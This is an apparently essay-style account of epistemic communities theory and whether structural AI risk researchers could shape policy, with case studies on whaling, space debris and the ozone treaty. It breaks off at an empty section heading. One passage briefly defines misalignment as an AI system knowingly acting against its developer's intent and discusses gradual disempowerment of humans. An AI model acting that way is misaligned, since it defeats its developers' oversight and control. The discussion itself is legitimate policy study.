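# Epistemic communities and the path of structural AI risk research into policy

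## What an epistemic community is and what structural AI risk means

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who agree about what causes a problem and want governments to act on it. The term comes from international relations, where scholars use it to explain why states sometimes cooperate on matters their leaders barely understand, such as the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. Structural AI risk, a newer term from AI policy research, is the risk of harm that arises from how artificial intelligence changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or wrongdoer. Connecting the two ideas raises the practical question of whether researchers who study structural AI risk could form an epistemic community, and whether governments would then listen to them.

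### Haas's definition

The political scientist John Ruggie used the phrase "epistemic community" in 1975 for people who share a whole way of looking at social reality. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, narrowed it to a specific group that a researcher could identify. His epistemic community is a usually small group of professionals with recognised competence in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They can come from several disciplines and countries, and they need not hold formal meetings, but they must share principled beliefs, causal beliefs, validity tests and a policy aim. The campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer, illustrates all four.

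Principled beliefs are shared values that give members a reason to do more than publish. For example, an atmospheric chemist might think that governments ought to protect people from extra ultraviolet light, even at some cost to industry.

Causal beliefs are shared views about what produces a problem and which actions would change it. In the ozone case, the belief was that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere and that the chlorine destroys ozone. Haas considers both parts of the definition equally important. Members must use their explanation of the damage to judge what different policies would achieve, so that a chemist who believes chlorine destroys ozone can also advise a minister on the effects of limiting CFC production.

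Validity tests are the standards members use to decide whether a claim in their field is sound. Ozone researchers relied on atmospheric measurements and computer models, most of which used up to about 150 chemical and photochemical processes to project ozone levels a century ahead. People who could not follow the models were at a disadvantage in the argument, and the debate became bad-tempered. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), his case study in the same special issue, Haas recalls a scientist at a non-governmental organisation describing the opposing groups as "Martians".

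The policy aim, which Haas calls a common policy enterprise, is the practical purpose for which members use their expertise, presumably because they think it will make people better off. The ozone group's aim was to have CFCs regulated.

Peter Haas uses "shared validity tests" to mean tests that members of the community set for themselves. Ernst Haas, another political scientist who wrote about such groups, wanted them to meet reality tests that outsiders also accept. Peter Haas thought this too ambitious. He observed that outsiders may well agree that the experts have standards but be unable to state or apply them. An epistemic community therefore supplies consensual knowledge, meaning claims that the relevant experts accept at a given time. Peter Haas's theory is about influence, and a community could be mistaken and still fit the definition.

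A subject can therefore have more than one epistemic community, and agreement within one does not mean that experts as a whole agree. *Epistemic Communities* (Dunlop 2011), a review of the research that followed Haas, describes Dunlop's own studies of growth hormones for livestock and of a hormone that raises milk yields. American and European experts read the same scientific evidence differently, and each side's reading helped to justify a different policy. Another study in the review describes an epistemic community on AIDS in South Africa that faced a "counter-epistemic community" with a different account of the disease and radically different prescriptions.

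### Telling a community from a lobby or a profession

Haas drew a figure to distinguish epistemic communities from the many other groups involved in policy. The distinctions depend largely on whether a group's members share causal beliefs and whether they work from an agreed base of knowledge.

Interest groups and social movements meet neither condition. Their members want the same outcome, but may have different ideas, or none, about how the problem arises. Haas illustrates the distinction with the regulation of whaling. The biologists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, the managers of the whaling industry formed an economic interest group, and environmentalists formed a lobbying coalition. The environmentalists and the biologists could want the same catch limit in a given year and still be different kinds of group.

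Legislators and government agencies also fail on both counts. In Haas's account, agencies work largely to preserve their missions and budgets. Members of an epistemic community often take jobs in these agencies, which is one way expert advice becomes policy, but the members keep their own goals.

A profession can resemble an epistemic community. Economists, for example, have common methods and a body of knowledge that most of them accept. But they lack the common values and common project that Haas also requires, so economists as a whole are a profession rather than an epistemic community. A subgroup such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community if its members work systematically on a concrete set of projects that reflect their shared views. The same reasoning would apply to computer scientists or political scientists who work on AI, since neither common training nor a common worry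 is enough to make them a community in Haas's sense.

Haas also distinguishes epistemic communities from interest groups by how they behave when new evidence undermines the causal beliefs behind their advice. He writes that the members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate, while an interest group would not. Dunlop quotes an earlier version, from 1990, in which the experts would "retract their advice or suspend judgement". She therefore treats causal beliefs and validity tests as the non-negotiable elements of the definition. A group that has lost its causal account and cannot repair it by its own standards has no basis for giving advice.

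This test is attractive but hard to apply, because it depends on what people would do if their evidence weakened, and a community whose evidence keeps getting stronger never has to show whether it would back down. Haas gives examples of experts who put their standards above their loyalties. Atmospheric scientists employed by industry stuck to their findings against their company's immediate economic interest. US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop personally opposed abortion, yet resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. A Catholic priest trained in carbon dating gave evidence against the claim that the Turin shroud was Christ's. These examples are about individuals, and none shows a whole network giving up a policy it had fought for.

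The line between a community and a lobby is probably less sharp in practice than it looks in the figure. Dunlop cites a survey of nuclear scientists in the United States and the European Union, which found that their policy preferences varied with their country and their place on the left-right spectrum. She also notes that groups of experts sometimes adjust their position to gain access to decision-makers before they have reached a consensus. An observer can still apply the distinction by asking any group of experts what finding would make them drop their recommendations.

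### Social scientists count

For Haas, members of an epistemic community can belong to any discipline or profession, not only the natural sciences, if it has a strong enough claim to knowledge that society values. They can use whatever methods their field considers appropriate. Several of the cases in the 1992 issue concern economists and engineers.

Nuclear arms control is the case furthest from laboratory science. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with a key role in creating the shared international understanding on which arms control depended. Its members had no nuclear war to study, so they used causal theories and abstract models, which shaped leaders' expectations of such a war because they seemed technical and "scientific". If Adler is right, experts can gain authority over a danger that nobody has yet observed. That is a useful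 precedent for people working on the future effects of AI, but a slightly uncomfortable one, because models of an event that has never happened are hard to refute.

Later scholars mostly did not follow this lead. Cross (2013) points out in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most of them narrowed the idea to groups of scientists. Others broadened it. Dunlop found that few of the 638 works citing Haas's essay, spread over 54 disciplines, identify a community by its four shared elements. More often, they use the term as a metaphor for any group of experts who give advice. Researchers of structural AI risk are already an epistemic community in that loose sense, but whether they meet Haas's definition is an open question.

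### Accident, misuse and structure

The idea of structural risk emerged as an objection to dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse, as most writers did in 2019. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way nobody intended, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system unethically, for instance to fake a video of a politician. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an article for the website Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in what is often a much longer causal chain. The proposed remedy is then to restrain the person who did wrong or repair the machine that failed.

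Their example is the railways of Europe before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war that few of them had sought. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered. But if the interpretation is right, the railways contributed to a catastrophe even though they worked as their designers intended and nobody misused them.

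Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if better behavior by one agent would have left the chance of harm roughly unchanged, because someone else in the same position would have faced the same pressures. In cases of misuse or accident, by contrast, the chance of harm would have fallen considerably if the malicious user or careless engineer had behaved better. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

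AI can influence its surroundings. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state track another's submarines and missile launchers, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if its intentions were purely defensive. Any fighting that followed need not involve an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is.

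Influence can also run the other way, when an AI system's surroundings contribute to what looks like a technical failure. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

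The Uber case also shows how hard the concept can be to define. Six years after the Lawfare article, Dafoe co-wrote a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists structural risks beside misuse, misalignment (an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent) and mistakes. It defines structural harms as those that come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. The Uber crash hardly qualifies under this definition, since a working brake on one car would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe could answer that the same pressures would have produced a similar crash somewhere else. The 2019 perspective covers more than the 2025 definition, and people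 who adopt different versions will disagree about which harms to count.

Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover every possibility. Terminology also varies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the field, uses "systemic" for threats that no single actor intended and that emerge as AI becomes part of complex global systems.

Shah and colleagues define structural risks but then set them aside. They explain that such risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is poorly placed to supply. This division of labour is reasonable, but it leaves the problem to people outside the engineering teams.

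One structural hypothesis that has become prominent since then is that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It could happen if individuals and institutions simply follow their local incentives, even if no AI system plots against anyone.

This remains a contested hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such gradual scenarios for all assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. On structural risk more broadly, a March 2026 study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents, *How are AI agents used?*, described the agents' structural risks as mostly theoretical.

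### A harm that somebody has to point out

A slow shift in who or what makes decisions leaves no visible damage to investigate, unlike a car crash, where investigators can ask who switched off the brake. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in gradual disempowerment, the losses of control may be so subtle that nobody detects them before people have given up their authority.

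Haas thought that experts have the most to contribute, and the most power, when the physical signs of a problem are unclear, because those who describe the problem then largely decide what the public will worry about. His example was the thinning of the ozone layer, which is invisible and lies seven to fifteen miles up.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe write about a subject close to Haas's, though they do not use his term. They want social scientists and historians to join the engineers and ethicists already working on AI policy, because many social scientists and historians have spent their careers studying outcomes that can occur without anyone intending them, from segregation to war. As proof that states can contain a technology's destabilising effects, they cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited ozone-destroying chemicals.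 The 1992 issue includes both nuclear arms control and the ozone layer among its cases of epistemic communities at work.

Atmospheric scientists studied the ozone layer, but Kulveit and colleagues think the study of gradual disempowerment will need economics, political science, sociology, cultural studies, complex systems, anthropology and institutional theory, and they list these only as examples. It is unclear who could bring a harm to a government's attention if it has no culprit, no date and no single discipline responsible for studying it.

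## How expert advice becomes policy

A harm with no culprit and no specific date can still come to a government's attention if officials realise that they do not understand a problem and ask an expert. Haas built his theory of epistemic communities around that request. He calls the theory's causal logic simple and divides it into uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation.

### From a puzzled minister to a settled routine

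Haas reserves the term "uncertainty" for situations in which the result of a decision depends on a physical or social process that ministers cannot follow, and on what other states do about it. Ministers routinely use political rules of thumb to guess at other governments' intentions, but those rules fail in such situations. Haas borrows the philosopher Jon Elster's description of decision makers who can at best list the possible outcomes, without assigning probabilities to them.

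Officials do not always notice that they are in this position. It often takes a crisis to break an institution's habits, and sometimes experts cause the crisis themselves by publishing a finding that reaches the newspapers. In a crisis, leaders may also no longer know who their allies are or which policy would keep them in office, and the usual procedures may stop working. Someone with a credible explanation is then unusually likely to be heard.

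Experts give a minister an interpretation of a problem, which is more useful to her than raw data or guesses. They explain what causes the problem, how it connects with other problems, and who would gain or lose if the government acted. She may then discover that her country has an interest she had never considered. Experts also narrow the options, because their account of the causes implies that some policies would not work. Haas quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power".

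Institutionalisation happens when members of the community take posts in ministries and international secretariats and their ideas become part of the routine. After that, the ideas' influence on policy owes much to inertia. Haas mentions Norway's oil ministry, which in the 1970s gave offshore rigs the safety rules it had earlier applied to oil tankers. Such inertia can preserve bad advice as well as good.

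Expert agreement does not always lead to a treaty. Economists reached a consensus that international agreements to manage commodity markets would bring no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate collapsed.

### The career of an idea

*Las comunidades epistémicas, el orden mundial y la creación de un programa* (Adler and Haas, 2009), the Spanish translation of the essay that closed the 1992 special issue, describes the same process as an evolution of ideas in four steps: innovation, diffusion, selection and persistence. Early choices about how to describe a problem limit later ones, and Adler and Haas compare this to birds, which cannot go back to an earlier body plan once they have a skeleton built for flight.

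Innovation often consists of putting a problem in a new category. When governments first had to decide how to handle services sold across borders, a group of experts persuaded them to treat these services as trade rather than as public or natural monopolies. Services therefore went to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forum for freer trade. If governments had categorized them differently, services might have gone to the UN Conference on Trade and Development, which Adler and Haas think would have led to more regulation.

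Diffusion is the spread of an idea to other countries through conferences, journals and colleagues. Community members in different countries can press several governments at once without planning to. If they convince only one government, their international influence is no greater than that government's, so it matters a good deal which one. The size of the community matters less, and those in the 1992 studies usually had fewer than 35 members.

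Politicians choose which expert advice to follow. Experts can help them decide what they want when a subject is new to them, but politicians who already know the subject tend to look for experts who agree with them. Most of the proposals in the 1992 cases were moderate and reformist, and politicians found them easier to accept once circumstances meant there was little to lose. Stricter limits on whaling, for example, became easier to adopt as the whaling industry declined.

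How long a policy lasts depends partly on whether the experts behind it continue to agree. Adler and Haas credit economists in the US government with helping to keep the country within GATT rules despite growing pressure for trade protection. The World Bank, by contrast, shifted abruptly from building infrastructure to fighting poverty to promoting exports as new groups of experts arrived with different views.

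### Showing that the experts made a difference

A government can do what experts recommend for reasons unrelated to the experts. Haas describes the research needed to rule this out as straightforward but painstaking. A researcher first identifies the community's members, for instance from names that recur on delegation lists or in the bylines of background reports. She then establishes what they believe from their early publications, speeches, legislative testimony and interviews. In fields that use formal models, she can check whether the members' equations contain the same key variables.

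Adler and Haas say that the 1992 studies carefully specify each community's beliefs as they stood before its members became involved in policy. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake an argument invented to defend a decision for the belief that caused it.

The researcher next traces whom the members advised and when, and asks which other credible outcomes their advice prevented. She also needs to compare countries where the community was active with countries where it was not, or compare the periods before, during and after its activity. If policy changed the same way everywhere, the experts probably did not cause the change. This comparison can be hard to make for a global problem, because almost all governments could have read the experts' publications. Dunlop recommends asking what officials would have learned had the experts not existed. Haas also suggested this method, but Dunlop finds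 that scholars rarely use it.

### Whaling: experts in a crowded field

The whale biologists, or cetologists, had to share their subject with industry managers and environmental campaigners, and to start from rules that the industry had helped to write. *International Management of Whales and Whaling* (Gambell, 1993) recounts that in the 1930s companies competing for Antarctic whales made agreements among themselves, and governments soon followed with their own. The governments' efforts led to a convention in 1946. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) calls the commission that regulated whaling a "whaling club" in its early years, while stocks of the large whales declined.

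According to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, the agreement that whaling should be biologically sustainable dates to the 1960s. This presumably strengthened the position of whale biologists, since it required estimates of how many whales the industry could take. Catches then fell dramatically. Adler and Haas say that the fall left governments worried and uncertain, and that the biologists were responsible for the new management procedures that followed.

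Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, identifies two major policy changes, the stricter procedures of 1974 and the commission's 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling. She finds that US efforts to make other countries comply were central to both, but that no government's choices can be explained without the influence of the managers, the cetologists and the environmentalists.

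The 1974 procedures fit Haas's sequence well, since there was a shock, officials were uncertain, and the experts had a method to offer. The moratorium fits less well because the experts were by then losing their unity. New models and better techniques for estimating the largest sustainable catch had sharpened disagreements among the cetologists, whose community eventually broke up into rival interest groups and smaller expert communities. Adler and Haas still credit the cetologists' earlier ideas with a residual influence on the moratorium. *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* agrees that improved scientific advice was an important reason for the move towards conservation, but says that the environmental movement later "hijacked" the commission amid strong political polarisation.

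These accounts are compatible if the biologists made conservation respectable and the campaigners then pushed it further than many biologists would have gone. On that reading, the moratorium protected whales but was not simply a success for the experts. The split among the cetologists is a more general warning, because they divided even as their science improved, and politicians pay less attention to a divided community.

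### Space debris: a harm that accumulates

Space debris resembles a structural harm more closely than whaling does. It consists of dead satellites, spent rockets and fragments of both, and anyone who launches something can add to it. Nobody wants it there, and if one country showed restraint, most of the problem would remain. Objects in low orbits travel at up to eight kilometres a second, so a collision with debris can destroy a working satellite.

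*The Influence of Epistemic Communities on International Political Negotiations* (Machoň 2023) traces how the issue of space debris moved through the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space. In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais warned that fragments from satellite collisions would make further collisions more likely, which would create more fragments. The following year the Czechoslovak astronomer Luboš Perek raised the problem inside the UN. As head of its office responsible for outer space, he was well placed to do so before most governments had shown any interest in expert advice.

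A subcommittee of national delegates first asked for a detailed study of space debris in 1987, nine years after the original warning. The study, by two international scientific bodies, the International Astronautical Federation and the Committee on Space Research, used telescope observations to show that the amount of debris was growing exponentially, and it listed the satellites known to have broken up. Some delegations wanted to put debris on the next agenda, but others thought this premature, and the subcommittee worked by consensus. In 1990 and again in 1991, the UN General Assembly called for the issue to go on the agenda.

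The count of objects in orbit seems to have helped, because delegates could follow it without mastering the physics and it kept rising. It also seems to have helped that the experts made use of accidents. In January 1978 the nuclear-powered Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive material over part of Canada. Contamination on the ground is a different danger from collisions in orbit, but the crash was dramatic, and the Committee on Space Research referred to it in a study that drew attention to debris in general. Drawing attention to a slow harm may require a dramatic event, even one that is not a very good example of the harm.

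A committee of the national space agencies later worked out technical measures, and the UN adopted guidelines for limiting new debris. Machoň treats the guidelines as evidence of the experts' influence. His case for calling these organisations epistemic communities is weaker, because he looks mainly at how they select members, how often they meet and whether they have a common culture, including a name and logo, and much less at what their members believe. The astronautical federation also admits space agencies and industry bodies, some of which have an interest in launches. By Haas's standards, it looks more like a professional association that contains an epistemic community.

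### Bargaining, cover and power

James Sebenius, who studies negotiation, objected in the 1992 issue that agreement among experts does not get a policy adopted. In Dunlop's summary, he thought people who share the experts' beliefs form only a "natural coalition" and have to bargain with others to turn it into a "winning coalition". If so, the experts may succeed by making deals, as everyone else does, and their knowledge may explain little of their success.

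Adler and Haas accept much of the description. In their account of food aid, the experts took it as given that American farmers needed export income, and concentrated on how to spend the aid budget well without questioning whether food aid should exist. But Adler and Haas also argue that knowledge changes which deals are possible. In the law of the sea negotiations, agreement about the economics of seabed mining gave the parties more compromises to choose from. In such cases bargaining and expertise are hard to separate, and the useful question is whether the negotiators would have found the same compromise without the experts.

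A more cynical objection is that governments decide first and consult experts afterwards. Haas admits that this happens. Officials may want advice to justify a policy they have already chosen, or figures to justify waiting, and they can share the blame with their advisers if things go wrong. Dunlop distinguishes communities that formed on their own among researchers from those that governments assembled for a purpose. One of her examples of the second kind is the Delors Committee on European monetary union, whose political sponsors had already settled on the goal and wanted advice on how to reach it.

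Haas replies that experts brought in as cover can end up moving policy towards their own goals. Dunlop's work on growth hormones offers some support for this. Political calculation shaped the European Commission's early dealings with its experts, but officials later absorbed more of the experts' outlook. Adler and Haas respond similarly to the suspicion that communities based in the United States merely spread American preferences. They concede that the evidence is mixed, but deny that any community they studied was just a mouthpiece. They also cite economists at the International Monetary Fund whose unorthodox policies for Peru ran against American aims.

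Haas says, however, that experts' influence remains bounded by the distribution of power within and between states, and he treats John Ikenberry's study of the economic settlement after the Second World War as the limiting case. British and American economists had more influence over money than over trade, which was more openly political. John Maynard Keynes thought they had beaten the isolationists in Congress fairly easily because monetary questions were so boring. The experts' consensus produced fixed exchange rates and a gold-backed dollar, but even on money, political force settled how much support deficit countries would receive and how they and their creditors would divide responsibility.

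This is probably the most damaging objection for structural AI risk, because a debate about who should hold power is unlikely to escape public attention for long.

### What officials learn, and how well the experts hold together

Dunlop's own criticism is that Haas tends to treat learning as experts filling a gap in officials' knowledge, which she calls a "deficit model". The model suits his early study of pollution in the Mediterranean, where experts had extreme influence, but more often officials know part of what they need and want help with the rest. Dunlop therefore asks separately who controls the knowledge behind a policy and who controls its objectives. For example, a ministry may defer to experts on how to reduce a risk but ignore them on how much risk to accept.

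She also thinks that scholars should stop judging experts' success by whether governments reach an international agreement, and look instead for changes in what officials believe, because experts are usually no longer involved by the time governments decide. This standard is fairer to the experts, but it is much easier to meet, since almost any competent briefing teaches an official something. A claim of influence still needs some link between what the official learned and what the government did.

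Cross doubts that uncertainty explains much about why experts succeed in influencing policy. Governments face uncertainty almost constantly, over pandemics, piracy, finance and most other issues, yet only some experts get their way. She grants that officials may be more likely to call on experts after a crisis, but not that the experts are then more likely to succeed. She hypothesizes that success depends more on a group's internal cohesion, which grows out of professionalism: demanding selection and training, frequent and preferably informal meetings, shared professional norms, and a common culture.

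Cross's evidence comes largely from the European Union. When their capitals send instructions that would break an existing consensus, senior military officers there sometimes skip the meeting and leave a deputy to read the instructions out. The cetologists also fit her hypothesis, since their authority declined when they split. But Cross perhaps underrates a drawback of cohesion. She expects strong social ties to help a group overcome disagreements about substance. If members agree because they get on well rather than because the evidence persuaded them, their consensus is a less reliable guide for a government than it appears.

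### Rule by experts

Critics of technocracy would worry about a community that is united, well informed and influential. Handing decisions to a small group of specialists can reduce the public's access to power, and specialists in one field may overlook what other fields know or what the policy is for.

Haas's reply deals mainly with bias. He agrees that social conditions shape technical advice, but denies that they shape all of it in the same way or that the distortions must last, since further study can expose them. Adler and Haas add that epistemic communities are not philosopher-kings, because they deal with particular problems for a limited time and the state remains the legitimate source of policy. Neither reply fully answers the objection, since unbiased experts are still unelected, and Adler and Haas themselves observe that expert advice can extend the state's control over some areas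 of life. A better defence would be that the experts explain the consequences of each option in public and leave the choice to people whom voters can remove. That defence works only if the experts do not quietly settle the choice when they draw up the options.

### Conditions for a candidate network

No study has established a definitive checklist, and a network could meet all of these conditions and still lose to a stronger interest. Judging by the cases and criticisms, though, a network that wants to influence policy as an epistemic community needs most of the following:

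- Its members agree on what produces the harm and which policies would reduce it, and the agreement can survive better evidence.
- Officials recognise the members as experts on this particular problem, and no equally respected group is telling them the opposite.
- The members can point to an indicator that people outside the network accept. Cross's survey of the literature suggests that experts persuade more easily with respected numbers than with subjective judgements, and more easily about natural systems than about social ones.
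- Outsiders believe that the members reached their conclusions free from political interference, and presumably from commercial interference as well.
- The members can reach senior decision makers in states that influence other states, preferably while those decision makers are still working out what the problem is. Some members eventually hold official posts themselves.
- Officials know that they are uncertain, and the network has a proposal ready that they can afford to adopt.

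## How scientists helped bring about the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals

The campaign against CFCs met more of these conditions than the efforts on whaling or space debris. It began with a scientific paper in 1974, and by 1990 governments had agreed to stop producing the main CFCs. Scholars mostly agree on what happened but disagree about why, especially about whether the scientists or the largest manufacturer deserves more credit.

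### A hypothesis and a boycott

CFCs sold well because they are cheap, non-toxic and very stable. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean electronic parts. By the mid-1970s, the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997).

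In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock built an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs, and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air. He assumed they were harmless. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, asked what eventually happened to them. Their answer, in the journal *Nature* in June 1974, was that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

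Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

First, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms combine into ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom is released. Because the reaction doesn't use up the chlorine, one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

Molina and Rowland campaigned against CFCs while the threat to ozone was still a hypothesis and nobody had observed any ozone loss caused by CFCs. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) describes a press conference at which the two chemists warned that a 10 percent loss of ozone could cause 80,000 more cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They called for a boycott and a ban of sprays containing CFCs.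 The industry bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two men were Soviet agents. DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for more research, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

Consumers began turning away from CFC sprays before the government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies followed. Pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and butane cans already existed, so the change was easy. By the time federal agencies banned non-essential CFC sprays in 1978, almost every American company had given them up. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also passed bans, but the rest of Europe kept using CFC sprays.

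The scientific case then weakened. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual ozone loss of 16 percent, and in 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the controls beyond sprays. But in 1982 and 1983 the Academy lowered its forecast to between 2 and 4 percent. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, quotes a 1984 newspaper article suggesting that the country had acted "more out of fear than foresight".

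In these years, the ozone researchers came closest to facing Haas's test of whether experts withdraw when new evidence undermines their causal beliefs. They carried on, but the new figures had only reduced the expected ozone loss and left the chlorine mechanism intact. The researchers could still truthfully say that CFCs destroy ozone, although it was harder to argue that the problem was urgent.

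The treaty that 34 countries agreed to in Vienna in March 1985 was mild. It committed them to cooperate on research, share information and adopt policies on activities that might alter the ozone layer. CFCs appeared only in an annex, as one of many substances that might affect the layer.

### A hole nobody had predicted

Two months later Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen steeply every spring since at least 1981. Japanese scientists had published similar measurements in 1984, but according to Andersen and colleagues they did not appreciate what they had found or take it to policymakers. Farman held news conferences and blamed CFCs, although he had no proof.

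The contrast supports Haas's view that officials need interpretation as well as data. It is also slightly awkward for him, because Farman's interpretation went further than his evidence, though it turned out to be right.

Models had predicted that ozone would thin slowly over many decades, so the ozone hole surprised experts as well as the public. Scientists argued over whether industrial chlorine or some natural process had caused it. Before they had settled this, EPA officials said publicly in 1986 that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere, and that September DuPont announced that it would support an international limit on CFCs.

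### The network and what Haas credits it with

By then, people who accepted the chlorine explanation held some important posts. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network as Haas describes it, names fourteen people, ten of them at American institutions:

| Where they worked | Members |
|---|---|
| UN Environment Programme (UNEP) | Mostafa Tolba, its executive director; Peter Usher |
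| EPA | Lee Thomas, its administrator |
| US State Department | John Negroponte; Richard Benedick |
| NASA | Robert Watson; Richard Stolarski |
| American universities | Rowland and Molina; Ralph Cicerone; Michael McElroy; Steve Wofsy |
| European research institutes | Paul Crutzen; Joseph Farman |

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas argues that this network affected when governments regulated CFCs and how strictly. Its members persuaded individuals and, in some places, took over decision-making channels. He thinks their influence on the US government and DuPont mattered most, because once those two had changed their positions, every other government and producer faced a different situation. His evidence includes more than 35 interviews in four countries and files from UNEP and the State Department.

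The membership list includes Benedick, the chief US negotiator, and Thomas, who ran the EPA. If both men belonged to the network, it influenced American policy almost by definition. A better test is whether the scientists had convinced these officials, and whether the officials then prevailed over colleagues who disagreed. One such colleague, at a briefing by the White House budget office, suggested personal protection against the sun, which led to a newspaper headline about sunglasses and hats.

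### Adding different chemicals together

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers. Countries were to freeze their use of the CFCs at 1986 levels and then cut it in steps to half those levels by the end of the century. They only had to freeze their use of the halons.

The negotiators had to decide what "half" meant for chemicals that do different amounts of damage. They used the ozone depletion potential, which is the ozone loss caused by a kilogram of a substance divided by the loss caused by a kilogram of CFC-11. Scientists estimate this ratio with models of the atmosphere. The Protocol gave CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, a value of 0.8 and CFC-115, a refrigerant, a value of 0.6.

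Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11, 100 tonnes of CFC-113 and 50 tonnes of CFC-115 a year. Its weighted total is

(100 × 1.0) + (100 × 0.8) + (50 × 0.6) = 210 tonnes.

Suppose a country's CFC use, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys, comes to 210 tonnes. A 50 percent cut leaves it 105. It could halve its use of each chemical. But if its electronics firms could not yet manage without CFC-113, it could keep using all 100 tonnes, which count as 80, give up CFC-115 and use 25 tonnes of CFC-11. The ozone layer would be no worse off than if the country had halved its use of each. Without a common unit, the delegates would have had to bargain over each chemical separately, and each country would probably have asked for an exemption for the one it needed most. The halons had their own limit, so a country could not use more of them by cutting its CFCs.

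Negotiators also needed a rule for deciding which country each chemical should be counted against. The US delegation proposed calculating a country's consumption as its production plus imports, minus exports and any amount it destroyed.

The unit later helped to sort the possible substitutes. HCFC-123, for example, has less than 2 percent of the ozone depletion potential of CFC-12, tonne for tonne. But it does not measure other kinds of harm. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) score close to zero because they contain no chlorine, and they looked like a lasting solution. They are also powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments amended the Protocol to phase them down.

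### From a cut to a ban

The evidence became much stronger just after the signing. Research aircraft found chlorine monoxide where ozone was disappearing over Antarctica. This compound forms in the first step of Molina and Rowland's cycle. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone had also fallen over the northern hemisphere, where most people live, by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter.

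Scholars describe the panel's conclusions differently. Maxwell and Briscoe say that the panel further confirmed the link between chlorine and ozone loss. In *Ozone and climate governance*, Grundmann (2018) says that its members agreed that ozone was declining globally but did not agree on the causes. These accounts can both be right if the first is about the Antarctic hole and the second is about the rest of the world.

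Mac McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont, had been the only industry member of the panel. When the findings came out, he and his colleague Joe Steed recommended that DuPont cut back its CFC production. Senior managers agreed within a week, and on 24 March, nine days after the panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

Tolba meanwhile organised four panels to advise the treaty's members on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. The panels gave the experts a permanent place in the negotiations, which is what Haas means by institutionalisation. In 1989 the technology panel concluded that countries could cut the five CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000.

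In London in June 1990, governments agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000 and added other chemicals to the list of controlled substances, including the solvent methyl chloroform. Developing countries had argued that they should not pay for a problem they had not made, since industrialised countries consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs. The richer countries therefore set up a fund to help developing countries switch away from the controlled chemicals. Two years later, governments brought most of the CFC deadlines forward to 1996.

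### What DuPont stood to gain

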